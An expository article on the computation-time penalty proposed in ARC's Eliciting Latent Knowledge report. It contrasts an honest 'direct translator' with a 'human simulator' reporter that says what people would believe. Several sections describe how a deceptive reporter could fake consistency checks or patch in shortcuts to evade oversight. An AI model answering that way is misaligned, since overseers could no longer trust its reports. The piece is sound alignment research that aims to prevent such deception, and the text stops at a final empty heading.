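# Penalizing computation time in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

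## The two reporters and the penalty on computation time

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world when the people asking cannot check the answer. People usually train a model to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judge correct. A model can earn that reward by reporting what it knows or by producing whatever a human judge would accept, and the two methods give different answers only where the judge is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and worked through a series of possible remedies. One remedy is to penalize the part of the system that answers questions for the computation time it uses, in the hope that looking up what the AI has already worked out is quicker than working out what a person would believe.

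### The SmartVault

Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses the running example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI does. The AI searches over possible sequences of actions. For each sequence, a trained model called the predictor uses the camera footage so far and the proposed actions to forecast what the camera will show next. Another model, trained on human ratings, scores the forecast footage, and the AI carries out a sequence that scores well.

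Only the footage gets a score, so a sequence of actions might score well even if it replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Christiano and his coauthors think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might get around all of them, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against his own security system is already in a bad position.

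Eliciting Latent Knowledge proposes questioning the predictor instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, then its internal computation must take the tampering into account, or the forecast would have been wrong. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the theft. The proposal therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the world. An owner who asks "Is the diamond in the room?" and gets a "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

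### One question, two ways of answering

How a reporter works depends on what is inside the predictor. As a simple case, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor contains a Bayes net, a network of variables and their probabilistic dependencies. One variable, or node, might represent the voltage on a wire and another whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the nodes whose values it has (the first part of the video and the actions), computes a joint probability distribution over the rest, and reads the second part of the video from that distribution.

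Inference, which means working out the probable values of unobserved nodes from observed ones, is the computationally demanding step. Generating a random scenario from a Bayes net is easy, since one can start at the top and sample each node in turn, but working back from an observation to its best explanation can be very hard.

The people who label the training data have a Bayes net too, with nodes for familiar things like diamonds and robbers. They watch both parts of the video, look at the actions, infer the values of their other nodes, and answer using the nodes the question is about.

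Now take a plan under which a thief removes the diamond and the camera goes on showing it. "Is the diamond in the room?"

ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. The predictor may have a node for each point in space that records what is there, but no node for the diamond's location. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond in the thief's bag, sets the human node for the diamond's location to "inside a robber's pack", and answers no.

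The unwanted reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and runs the human's own inference on them. The video shows a diamond, and a person would see no trick in the actions, so the reporter answers yes. It doesn't use the predictor's information about the thief, though that information is available to it. Both terms remain in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under different standards of oversight, introduces ELK through this pair of reporters.

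### Why the training data cannot decide

Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so the obvious approach is to train on easy ones. A weak AI whose attempts at tampering are always easy to spot runs the vault, and people answer questions about what happened. They can learn everything that matters from the footage, so what they would believe matches what they should believe. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), so training on these labels doesn't favor either one.

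Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss, while the direct translator gets a higher loss for answering correctly. Christiano and his coauthors mostly set label errors aside and study the case where the data contain none. They see several ways to reduce error rates, and they expect that a method that reliably picked the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a few errors.

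An earlier post by Christiano, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, discusses the hope that honest answering is the more natural thing for a model to learn. It calls the direct translator the "intended policy" and treats the human simulator as one form of the "instrumental policy". His *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gives a reason to expect the opposite, using invented numbers. In his example, the AI's model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. That model already includes people, so predicting their answers might take only 1,000 more bits, enough to point to the right part of the model. Translating the model into human language might take 10,000, because the meanings of words must also be specified. A training process that favors short descriptions would then favor the human simulator by 9,000 bits. The 2021 report mostly drops the assumption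 that the simulator uses the predictor's model of people, on the grounds that a simulator with its own model of people is a simpler and more general threat.

Better labels are of limited help. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find, and a human operator deliberately exploits number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the question wrong and the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net would check all hundred, so this improved human simulator also matches the labels. It still fails on attacks that rely on physics no human understands, which are the kind the owner most needs to hear about.

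If the reporters can't be distinguished by their answers, training needs another way to choose between them. Eliciting Latent Knowledge considers regularizers, which are terms added to the training loss that favor some models over others that answer equally well. A regularizer can depend on how a reporter is built or on the computation it does.

### What it takes to defeat a proposal

Eliciting Latent Knowledge tests each idea with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent or that training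 would find the good reporter. If that fails, the builder starts again with a new strategy.

One plausible counterexample is enough to rule out a strategy, however unlikely it is. Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses the same reasoning to answer the objection that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. It agrees that a real network would be messier, but a predictor could work that way, at least in part, and a strategy that is supposed to work for any predictor has to work for this one.

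The breaker's counterexample counts only if the reporter's answer is plainly wrong about something as concrete as whether a diamond is in a room, and the AI understands the question and has the knowledge to answer it correctly. A borderline case, such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, does not count, and neither does a theft that also fools the predictor.

The standard is this severe because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people in the relevant respects, with little warning and little time to find another. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious failure. ARC also applied the standard in a public contest in early 2022. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a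 winning entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would need a new one. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes, though most of the entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

A defeat in this game therefore shows only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work. It doesn't tell us how often the strategy would fail on the networks people actually train.

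### The charge for time

The speed penalty is a regularizer that charges the reporter for the computation it uses:

total loss = answer loss + λ × time per question

Here λ is a positive number that sets how heavily computation time is penalized. Suppose the human simulator takes 5 seconds to answer and the direct translator takes 2, and both answer every training question correctly. At λ = 0.1, the simulator's total loss is 0.5 and the translator's is 0.2. When the answer losses are equal, the faster reporter has the lower total loss for any positive λ.

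Christiano and colleagues spell this out in a few lines of pseudocode, with λ set to 0.1. A person poses a question that people can answer without ambiguity. The predictor's internal state for that situation goes to the reporter, the reporter answers, and the person assigns a loss, which is zero for a good answer. The penalty function notes the time, runs the reporter, and returns the number of seconds that have passed. The clock starts only after the predictor has finished its own inference, so the reporter gets the use of that work for free. (Other versions of the penalty charge for some of it.)

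Eliciting Latent Knowledge notes that the penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs. Many neural networks perform the same operations on every input, whatever their parameters are. For such a network the penalty is a constant, so it has no effect on training. The reporter therefore needs a design that can stop early on some questions or skip some of the work. In practice, according to the paper, one would calculate the running time from the architecture and the input rather than measure it, because training follows gradients and a measured time doesn't provide one.

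The direct translator should be faster because the human simulator has to do inference in the entire human Bayes net to answer even one question. To decide whether the diamond is in the room, the human simulator must find the best explanation of the whole video, including the guards, the doors, the lighting and whatever else a person would take into account. The direct translator can use the explanation that the predictor already found when making its forecast, so it only has to look up the part about the diamond. The difference in computation time should be largest for a single simple question, so Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers training a reporter on one narrow kind of question at a time, or setting a hard limit on computation instead of a penalty.

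This claim is about running time, which is different from description complexity, the amount of information needed to specify a model. A short program can take longer to run than a long one. In Christiano's example with invented numbers, the human simulator was the shorter of the two models, but it could still be the slower. The intuition assumes that looking something up still takes little computation when the predictor is enormous, which is doubtful.

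### An impossibility theorem and its scope

A 2026 impossibility theorem for ELK formalizes the tie between the two reporters. It uses a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decision (here, its answer) and its reward. An evaluator rewards the agent when the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An answer counts as honest if the agent considers it the most probable. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is the counterpart of the human simulator.

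If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that answers optimally according to the training feedback is dishonest. Even with perfect feedback, a strategy that doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others may produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training.

Both results assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that questions are only about the values of those variables. The result about mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. The tie remains even though the shared variables make the problem easier by removing the difficulty of translating between two different pictures of the world, which takes up most of the 2021 report.

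The theorem doesn't cover a penalty on computation, because it is about strategies that depend only on the agent's behavior. In its formalism, an agent is a rule that assigns a way of answering to each situation, and running time isn't included. The penalty could even help where the labels contain mistakes, because the reporter with the lowest total loss may not be the one that agrees best with the labels. In the example above, the direct translator's time penalty is 0.3 lower than the other reporter's, so it still has the lower total loss if contradicting mistaken labels adds less than 0.3 per question on average.

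The exemption is narrow, though. The theorem defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training might produce either. A strategy that penalizes computation time still counts as indifferent if the developers don't know which reporter is faster. To qualify for the exemption, they need an argument that the direct translator is the faster of the two on the training questions.

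## Comparing their costs as the predictor grows

The direct translator starts from an explanation that the predictor has already found, but it still has to locate the relevant part and express it in human terms. That may take longer in a bigger predictor. Suppose the predictor has a node for each point on a one-centimeter grid of the vault, and the direct translator searches the nodes for the diamond. A more detailed predictor with a one-millimeter grid would have a thousand times as many nodes, and searching them all would take a thousand times as long.

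Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor whose Bayes net has 10^13 nodes. They think that at that size, almost any question might require the translator to look at many nodes and do something with each, which could take a lot of computation even if each node requires little.

The human simulator does its inference in the human Bayes net, which stays the same size when someone builds a larger predictor. If that inference takes a fixed amount of time while the direct translator's time grows with the predictor, the direct translator becomes the slower reporter once the predictor is large enough. The speed penalty then does harm by favoring the human simulator, since the answers alone favored neither reporter.

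### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose human inference takes 10^9 steps per question and translation takes 0.01 steps per node, perhaps because the translator reads one node in a hundred and takes one step for each node it reads. In the last column of the table, the simulator's step count grows with the predictor, at 0.05 steps per node.

| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Simulator with a fixed cost | Simulator with a growing cost |
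|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^8 steps | 10^9 steps | 5 × 10^8 steps |
| 10^11 | 10^9 steps | 10^9 steps | 5 × 10^9 steps |
| 10^13 | 10^11 steps | 10^9 steps | 5 × 10^11 steps |

The translator is ten times faster than the simulator, whose computation time is fixed, when the predictor has 10^10 nodes. They tie at 10^11 nodes, and the translator is a hundred times slower at 10^13. The tie occurs when the number of nodes equals the simulator's computation time divided by the translator's time per node. If the translator needed only one node in a million, it would still become slower than the simulator once the predictor exceeded 10^15 nodes.

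The breaker needs only one plausible predictor beyond that point, so the exact size doesn't matter for the worst-case argument, though it would in practice. Christiano and his coauthors suggest that the messiness of real networks could delay this kind of failure, since most of a network's parameters may not belong to a single world model in which it does inference. As a caricature, they say that a method that works for tidy Bayes nets of up to 10^9 parameters might keep working for a real network of up to 10^12.

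### A simulator that does its best

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the human simulator's computation time is fixed. To match the labels of the operator who hacked the camera, the human simulator has to do the best inference it can in the human Bayes net.

Exact inference in that net would take a fixed amount of computation, but it is implausible that any computer could do it, because the world contains inference problems whose difficulty grows exponentially (breaking a code is an extreme case). A simulator with more computing power could therefore nearly always consider another explanation of the footage or work out an explanation's consequences in more detail. If it does, it will use more computation as computers get bigger, which also lets people build bigger predictors.

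A larger predictor also helps the direct translator, because the predictor can do more of the inference itself, and that work doesn't count toward the reporter's computation time. Suppose the camera footage flickers, and the predictor considers a million possible causes before settling on a loose cable. The direct translator can look up that answer, but the human simulator gets only the footage, so it has to search for the cause again. With two million possible causes, the simulator's search might take twice as long, while the translator would still look up one answer.

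The direct translator could therefore keep an advantage as AI systems grow, because it reuses the predictor's inference. In the last column of the table, the simulator's computation time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the translator is five times faster at every size, including 10^13 nodes.

But growth in the simulator's computation time is not enough by itself to make the translator faster. If the simulator took 0.005 steps per node instead of 0.05, it would be faster than the translator at every size. If its computation time grew only with the square root of the number of nodes, the translator might be faster at first, depending on the constants, but it would eventually be slower whatever they were.

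### Why easy questions restore the counterexample

Under a time penalty, a simulator may not use all the computation available to it. Suppose it answers every training question correctly after 10^9 steps. Its answer loss is then zero, so further inference would only increase its total loss. Training therefore favors a simulator that stops at 10^9 steps, whether the predictor has 10^10 nodes or 10^13. The training questions determine how much inference the simulator needs, so if they are easy enough, its computation time does not grow with the predictor.

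Christiano and colleagues give this counterexample. It holds even if inference in the human Bayes net is hard in general, because the simulator only has to get the training questions right without too much computation and can do badly on everything else.

A difficult question gives the direct translator an advantage only if the predictor has solved the underlying problem and the simulator can't solve it with as little computation. If the predictor fails to solve the problem, the translator has no solution to look up, and both reporters get the question wrong.

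The hacked camera could provide such a problem, but not with only a hundred vulnerabilities, because the simulator could check them all quickly. With a hundred billion to check, the simulator might need far longer than the translator, but only if the predictor had some way to find the right one. Christiano and his coauthors could not rule out a set of questions with this property, so they considered the counterexample much less discouraging than those they had found for other proposals.

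### The comparison in the Game of Life

The SmartVault is too vague for an exact comparison of running times, so an appendix to the 2021 report replaces it with the Game of Life, a simple artificial world devised by the mathematician John Conway. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead.

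In the appendix, these rules are the fundamental physics of the world, and the predictor has learned them. It assigns probabilities to possible histories of the whole grid, cell by cell. To do inference, it discards the histories that don't fit the observations and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

The people in this world can't see individual cells. They see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. A type D object has five cells and moves diagonally. A type E object has 13 cells and moves in a straight line along the grid. When two objects collide, they become "active", a catch-all category for patches that grow and shrink unpredictably. On each step, an active patch has a 10% chance of becoming stable and a 2% chance of emitting a D. The cells follow deterministic rules, so these percentages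 reflect details that people can't see. People also do inference by discarding histories that don't fit their observations, but they consider histories of objects rather than cells.

Suppose the question is how likely a D is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator converts "D" into the corresponding pattern of cells. It checks each of the predictor's histories for that pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator works out the counts people would observe in each of the predictor's histories. It runs human inference on each history's counts to get the probability of a D, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the predictor's probability for that history.

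Both reporters go through the same list of the predictor's histories, so the comparison depends on how much computation each does per history. The appendix assumes that three operations take little computation: converting an object into its cell pattern, extracting the counts from a history of cells, and checking whether a history of objects contains a particular object. The remaining computation is pattern matching for the translator and human inference for the simulator.

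Matching a pattern of *s* cells requires comparing every cell, so it takes time proportional to *s*. Human inference works with counts, and the appendix assumes that if the objects people recognize were made of more cells, each count would cover a larger area. Checking an object history against the counts would then take longer for larger objects, but the time would grow more slowly than *s*.

The appendix doesn't give a formula for this slower growth. Suppose that, for a pattern of *s* cells, the direct translator takes *s* steps and the human simulator takes 10^4 × √*s*. At 10^6 cells, the translator takes 10^6 steps and the simulator takes 10^7. At 10^8 cells, both take 10^8 steps. At 10^10 cells, the translator takes 10^10 steps and the simulator takes only 10^9. If the constant were larger than 10^4, the simulator would still eventually take fewer steps, but only for larger patterns.

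Reusing the predictor's computation doesn't prevent this either. The predictor has already computed which cell histories fit the observations, and both reporters can use those histories without recomputing them. But the predictor forecasts by applying the rules to cells, so it never has to check whether some group of cells forms a D, and the translator has to do that itself.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the translator compares every cell. If it could recognize an object from a sample of cells, its computation time could grow much more slowly, though it would make some mistakes. The comparison also assumes that the number of human hypotheses stays fixed as the objects get larger. The appendix's pseudocode for human inference goes through every object history that people consider possible, which could be an astronomical number. If people considered more histories as the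 world became more detailed, the simulator's computation time would rise as well. Even with a fixed number of histories, the translator might become slower than the simulator only at a size that nobody would ever build. The appendix therefore concludes only that the translator could be the slower reporter, which is enough for the breaker's counterexample.

### Why reuse saves more time than description

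The same appendix compares the two reporters' description complexity and reaches a similar result. The direct translator's description must include the cell pattern for each object, and its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator's description must include the rules for how objects behave, which the appendix assumes grow more slowly.

Description length and computation time don't have to rise together, though. A pattern of 10^8 cells that repeats the same hundred cells has a short description, but checking every cell still takes 10^8 steps.

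In online discussion of the 2021 report, a reader asked why reuse should help with time and not with description complexity, since a translator that relies on the predictor's work should need less specification of its own. The reply was that reuse does shorten the translator's description, but by at most the length of the human model's description, which doesn't depend on the predictor. If the human model takes, say, 10^10 bits to describe, the translator loses this advantage once its own description is longer than that.

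Running time has no such limit. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a computer can spend a second or a year looking for the best move. Inference in a human model of fixed length might likewise take 10^12 steps on one computer and 10^18 on a larger one that searches more thoroughly. The direct translator can avoid all of those steps, so the number it can avoid grows with the available computing power. The number it avoids in training still depends on how much inference the questions require from the simulator.

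### Whether AI helpers make the simulated human grow

The comparison so far assumes that the human Bayes net stays the same size, but people can learn. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up science, so that people understand more of what the predictor understands and can label harder cases. The human simulator would then have to imitate a person who had learned as much as the assistants could teach. A larger predictor comes with a larger training budget, and some of it could go toward better assistants. On this view, the simulator would need a longer description and more computation time as the predictor grew.

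Another reader made this objection to the counterexample for description complexity. The reply was that it had some force for both measures, but that running time was more promising for two reasons. There may be an upper limit on the complexity of the best account of the world people could reach through science, but people could plausibly keep producing problems that take more computation to solve.

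The other reason is that giving the assistants many parameters of their own would make training much more expensive, so they would probably share most of theirs with the predictor. The simulated human would then contain little that the predictor didn't already contain, which limits how much extra description it needs. Computation is easier to increase, because ruling out the bad reporters may not take many high-quality labels. Developers could therefore use vastly more computation to produce each label than the reporter uses to answer. The reply described these as differences of degree and didn't express a strong view.

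Whether the assistants restore the translator's advantage depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast the predictor grows. Christiano and his coauthors give a reason for pessimism elsewhere in the report. Gradient descent, which trains the predictor through many small adjustments, may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than science does. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take much more computation to train. If most knowledge were like this, a fixed share of the computation would produce a human Bayes net that fell further and further behind the predictor's. The simulator's computation time could then grow while the translator's grew faster, as in the Game of Life.

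### Limits on the cost of translation

Christiano and his coauthors accept that the computation the direct translator needs has no upper limit, but they don't think it can be arbitrarily large relative to the predictor's. The translator might, for example, always need 0.1% of the predictor's computation. It would then take 10^11 steps for a predictor that takes 10^14, and 10^14 steps for one that takes 10^17. The translator's computation would grow without limit, but running both would never take much more computation than running the predictor alone. Without a limit relative to the predictor, the translator could be too slow for anyone to run, and ELK might be hopeless whichever reporter the penalty favored.

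"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a narrow definition of knowledge, in which the predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to get a lower loss. The fact then has a role in the predictor's computation. Translating it should take no more computation time than the part of the computation in which it has that role, plus an amount that depends only on the human model. The paper presents this limit as a hope and does not prove it.

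A broader definition of what the predictor knows would remove the limit on the reporter's work. Suppose the predictor counted as knowing everything that someone could infer from its internal state. A predictor that represented the positions of a row of dominoes would then count as knowing how they would fall, even if it had never simulated the fall. The reporter would have to run that simulation itself, and inferring other facts could take far more computation than the predictor had done.

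A compromise is to count a fact as known only if a short, fast program can extract it from a record of the predictor's computation. The program first indicates whether it can determine the fact, and if it can, it gives the answer. One version of the requirement is

*K* + log *T* < *L*

where *K* is the length of the program, *T* is its running time, and *L* is a chosen limit. With logarithms to base 2 and lengths in bits, a program that is ten bits shorter can run about a thousand times longer. The formula puts a ceiling on the time needed to extract any fact that counts as known, but the predictor might use facts that don't meet the requirement. One conjecture is that if an AI's plans depend on a fact in an important way, then a program that meets a fairly low limit can extract it. Nobody has proved this, and training might still fail to find the program.

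Even a firm limit on the direct translator's computation relative to the predictor's would not make it faster than the human simulator. In the example with invented numbers, if the predictor takes 10 steps per node, the translator always uses 0.1% of the predictor's computation. At 10^13 nodes, the translator takes 10^11 steps, while a human simulator that only has to answer easy questions takes 10^9.

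## Choosing training questions and checks that make honesty cheaper

The speed penalty fails for large predictors if the human simulator can answer the training questions with little inference. Harder questions might fix this, but Christiano and colleagues attach two conditions. The questions must contain inference problems hard enough to slow the simulator down. Using direct translation to avoid that work must also save more time per unit of added complexity than any other change to the simulator.

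### Questions that slow down only the simulator

Christiano and his coauthors use encryption as an extreme case of hard inference. Suppose a human operator writes a message, encrypts it and holds the result up to the camera. The operator can label questions about the message correctly, but anyone who sees only the encrypted version would need an impractical amount of computation to recover the text. The human simulator therefore gets these questions wrong. The direct translator does too, because the predictor can't break the code either, so the questions favor neither reporter.

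A weaker code might favor the translator. Suppose the message gives the time a guard will leave, which affects what the camera will show, so the predictor tries all 2^40 possible keys (about a trillion) to decode it. The translator can then look up the message in a few steps, while the simulator might need a trillion steps to find it again. With 2^20 keys (about a million), the simulator's search would be too short to matter, and with 2^128, the predictor would fail to decode the message. Useful questions have to be hard enough to make the simulator's search long, but easy enough for the predictor to answer. They also have to concern facts that help the predictor forecast the footage, since training doesn't reward it for working out anything else.

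Even with a well-chosen code, training may not produce a direct translator. The simulator could copy the key from the predictor's internal state and still simulate a person for everything else. Suppose this change adds 10^4 bits to the simulator's description and saves 10^12 steps, or 10^8 steps per bit. Replacing the whole simulator with a direct translator might add 10^8 bits and save only slightly more than 10^12 steps, or about 10^4 steps per bit. Training could then produce the patched simulator, which reads coded messages correctly but still reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage shows it in place. To prevent this, the training questions would need to include so many kinds of hard problem that separate shortcuts for all of them would take more bits to describe than a direct translator. Nobody has shown how to build such a dataset.

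The Alignment Research Center also received contest entries that proposed making questions harder by hiding random parts of the input. A simulator would then have to work out whether the hidden part contained a clue that would reveal the theft to a person. The counterexample is a modified simulator that gives the best answer it can under this uncertainty, assuming a person was confident enough to label the question. Inference from partial footage can take more work, but any predictor that runs on partial footage has to do it too.

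### Comparing answers across inputs

A consistency check tests whether a reporter's answers to different inputs are consistent with each other. The human simulator gives whatever answer would convince a person who saw only that input. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same footage, but the edge of a fake screen is visible in only one. The simulator reports tampering only in that one. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the reporter mentions tampering only when a person could see it.

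Christiano and colleagues hope that such checks would make dishonest answers take more computation. To pass, a dishonest reporter might have to work out its answers for other inputs before answering about the current one. If the trainers choose the inputs at random, the reporter can't compute which ones they chose, and there are more than 10^23 ways to choose ten inputs from a thousand. The direct translator doesn't need this extra computation, because its answers all come from the predictor's model of the world.

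A similar effect appears in complexity theory, where a weak verifier questions powerful "provers" who may lie. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say with a moderate amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate must give consistent answers without knowing what the verifier has asked the other, and in general they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. With two provers, honesty is the best strategy for a much broader class of problems. The comparison with ELK is loose because the verifier checks a precise mathematical claim, while a person checking a reporter has an incomplete and sometimes mistaken understanding of the world.

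Christiano and his coauthors suspect that for any set of checks, some dishonest strategy can pass them all. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually need other grounds, such as simplicity, to choose between several consistent stories. A speed penalty favors honesty only if the dishonest strategy takes more computation than answering honestly. Passing the checks depends mostly on the human's model, so the computation needed might not grow with the size of the predictor, but Christiano and his coauthors don't consider this argument conclusive.

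### A clue that people don't understand

One check is to look for strange correlations. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. The SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The footage therefore shows a diamond about 2% of the time.

Now suppose there is a clue, X, that the AI's plan repeatedly accesses one location in a computer's memory. This can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera's output. The predictor has learned this, so given X it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defense, which gives about a 50% chance that the camera shows a diamond. A person who sees X but doesn't know what it does still assigns 1% to each, and so expects only a 2% chance of seeing a diamond.

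The direct translator passes on the predictor's probabilities of 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%.

The human simulator starts from the predicted footage. Half of the videos show no diamond, and for those it reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond. The other half show a diamond, which a person would explain by tampering or by a successful defense. The person considers these equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.01 / 0.02, or 50%, given the video. The probability of both is (0.01 × 0.01) / 0.02, or 0.5%. Averaging over all the videos halves these figures, to 25% for tampering, 25% for a safe diamond and 0.25% for both. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both, apparently without the final halving, but either figure is far below the 6.25% expected if tampering and a safe diamond were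 independent.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |

The simulator's answers are negatively correlated because either explanation makes the other unnecessary. Once a person assumes someone hacked the camera, the picture of a diamond is no longer a reason to think the SmartVault stopped the robber.

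To look for this pattern, the trainers run the predictor on many inputs and have the reporter answer, for each one, whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. They use the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations of answers to check whether the diamond looks safe more often when X is present than people expect. If it does, the regularizer penalizes a negative correlation between tampering and safety. If it looks safe less often than people expect, the simulator's error is in the other direction, and the regularizer penalizes a positive correlation.

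Christiano and his coauthors went further and asserted that in cases like this the simulator's correlation would be more negative than the direct translator's, whatever the translator reported. In online discussion, a reader pointed out that the simulator's answers depend only on the human's probabilities and on how often the diamond looks safe. Suppose that, given X, tampering and a successful defense each have a 25% chance but never happen together. The diamond again looks safe half the time, so the simulator still reports 25% for tampering, 25% for a successful defense and 0.25% for both. The translator correctly reports 25%, 25% and 0%, and gets a slightly larger penalty. The respondent accepted that such cases exist, for instance when someone in the environment wants to produce them, but argued that they should be rare. Events in the world should be more positively correlated than people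 expect about as often as they are more negatively correlated.

### Faking the right correlations

A reporter could pass this check without translating. It would start with the human simulator's answers and search the current input for a clue that gives them a suspicious correlation. It would then change some answers to push the correlation the other way, while keeping them compatible with the footage. It would repeat this for other clues until the gain in consistency outweighed the loss from answers people find less natural.

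In the tampering example, the reporter could report both tampering and a successful defense for about 17% of the videos that show a diamond, instead of 0.5%. Over all the videos, it could then report 29% for tampering, 29% for a safe diamond and 8.6% for both. This would remove the correlation by making the two events look independent, but the reporter's estimate for a safe diamond would still be 29%, while the predictor's estimate is 1%. By adjusting its answers further, the reporter could look more consistent than the direct translator.

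Most of this work depends only on the human Bayes net, so it takes far less computation than translating from an enormous predictor. The exception is finding out whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond looks safe given X. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs that contain X, which might take longer than direct translation.

Christiano and colleagues describe a method that takes less computation than translation. Suppose the human Bayes net has N nodes and the predictor's has 10^12 × N. The reporter could use an intermediate model with 2N nodes and treat its disagreements with the human model as the human's errors. If each run takes one step per node, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000 × N steps. A translator that reads one in a million of the predictor's nodes, at one step each, takes 10^6 × N steps, which is 500 times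 as many.

One reader doubted that such a small model would be good enough. It might capture the memory trick, but other plans could use attacks that only the full predictor can model. On those inputs the reporter couldn't identify which correlations to correct, so it would fail the check and the direct translator would do better. Training should then favor the translator if consistency is given the right weight.

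The reply was that the dishonest reporter can do slightly worse on consistency and still have a lower total loss, because it does better on speed and simplicity. Suppose that one training input in a thousand contains an attack the intermediate model doesn't understand, and that failing the check there adds 1 to the loss. The average loss rises by only 0.001, which a small reduction in computation time could outweigh.

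The reader then asked why the difference should be slight, since a model with 2N nodes would presumably correct only a small fraction of the discrepancies between the human model and one with 10^12 × N nodes. According to the reply, the largest model isn't that much better at prediction than the intermediate one. A vague idea of how wrong people are would remove most of a suspicious correlation, and the intermediate model would probably detect the largest errors.

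That is plausible for errors that come up often in training. It doesn't help with attacks the intermediate model can't recognize, so the counterexample requires those to be rare in the training data. They may well be rare, because people can't deliberately construct attacks they don't understand.

Trainers could give consistency absolute priority and use speed only to break ties. But people are systematically wrong about some correlations, so a direct translator that reports the real ones could fail checks that the dishonest reporter passes. The reader agreed that a high enough penalty for failed checks would then reward dishonesty, and asked about a check on which the direct translator always has the lowest expected loss. The person who replied suspected that a counterexample would still exist but was not certain.

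### Starting with a small predictor

Trainers could also start with a predictor small enough for direct translation to be fast, then gradually enlarge it. In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for this approach to Derek Shiller, to Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and to Oam Patel.

The approach uses a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last and each with its own reporter. For the first predictor, direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer, so a penalty on description or time could select it. From then on, training favors small changes from one reporter to the next. Suppose it takes 10^4 bits to adapt the translator to the next predictor and 10^6 bits to specify a human simulator. Adapting the translator is then the smaller change at every step. After a thousand steps the adaptations total 10^7 bits, more than the simulator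 needs, but training still favors the translator because the penalty applies to each change separately. A penalty on each reporter's full running time would favor the simulator again once the predictor was large enough.

ARC relates this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers. On that view, a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates and becoming dishonest takes a larger one.

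The counterexample is a predictor that adds a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor might track individual cells, or it might track objects, as the people in that world do. There may be no useful method halfway between the two, but the predictor can still change gradually by averaging the two forecasts and giving the new one a weight of 1%. Even at that weight, the direct translator has to change abruptly, because it needs a second translator for what the new method represents. If the second translator takes 10^7 bits and a human simulator 10^6, adding the simulator is the smaller change. The reporter then translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a human for the rest, relying more on simulation as the new method gains weight.

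The predictor might learn to convert between the two methods to make its own forecasts. It could track objects most of the time and switch to cells when it needed more detail about an important region, and the reporter could perhaps reuse that conversion. ARC answers that the breaker can also assume the conversion takes many bits to describe, so the predictor's forecasts would improve more if training used the same bits for the new method.

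### Making honest answers save work

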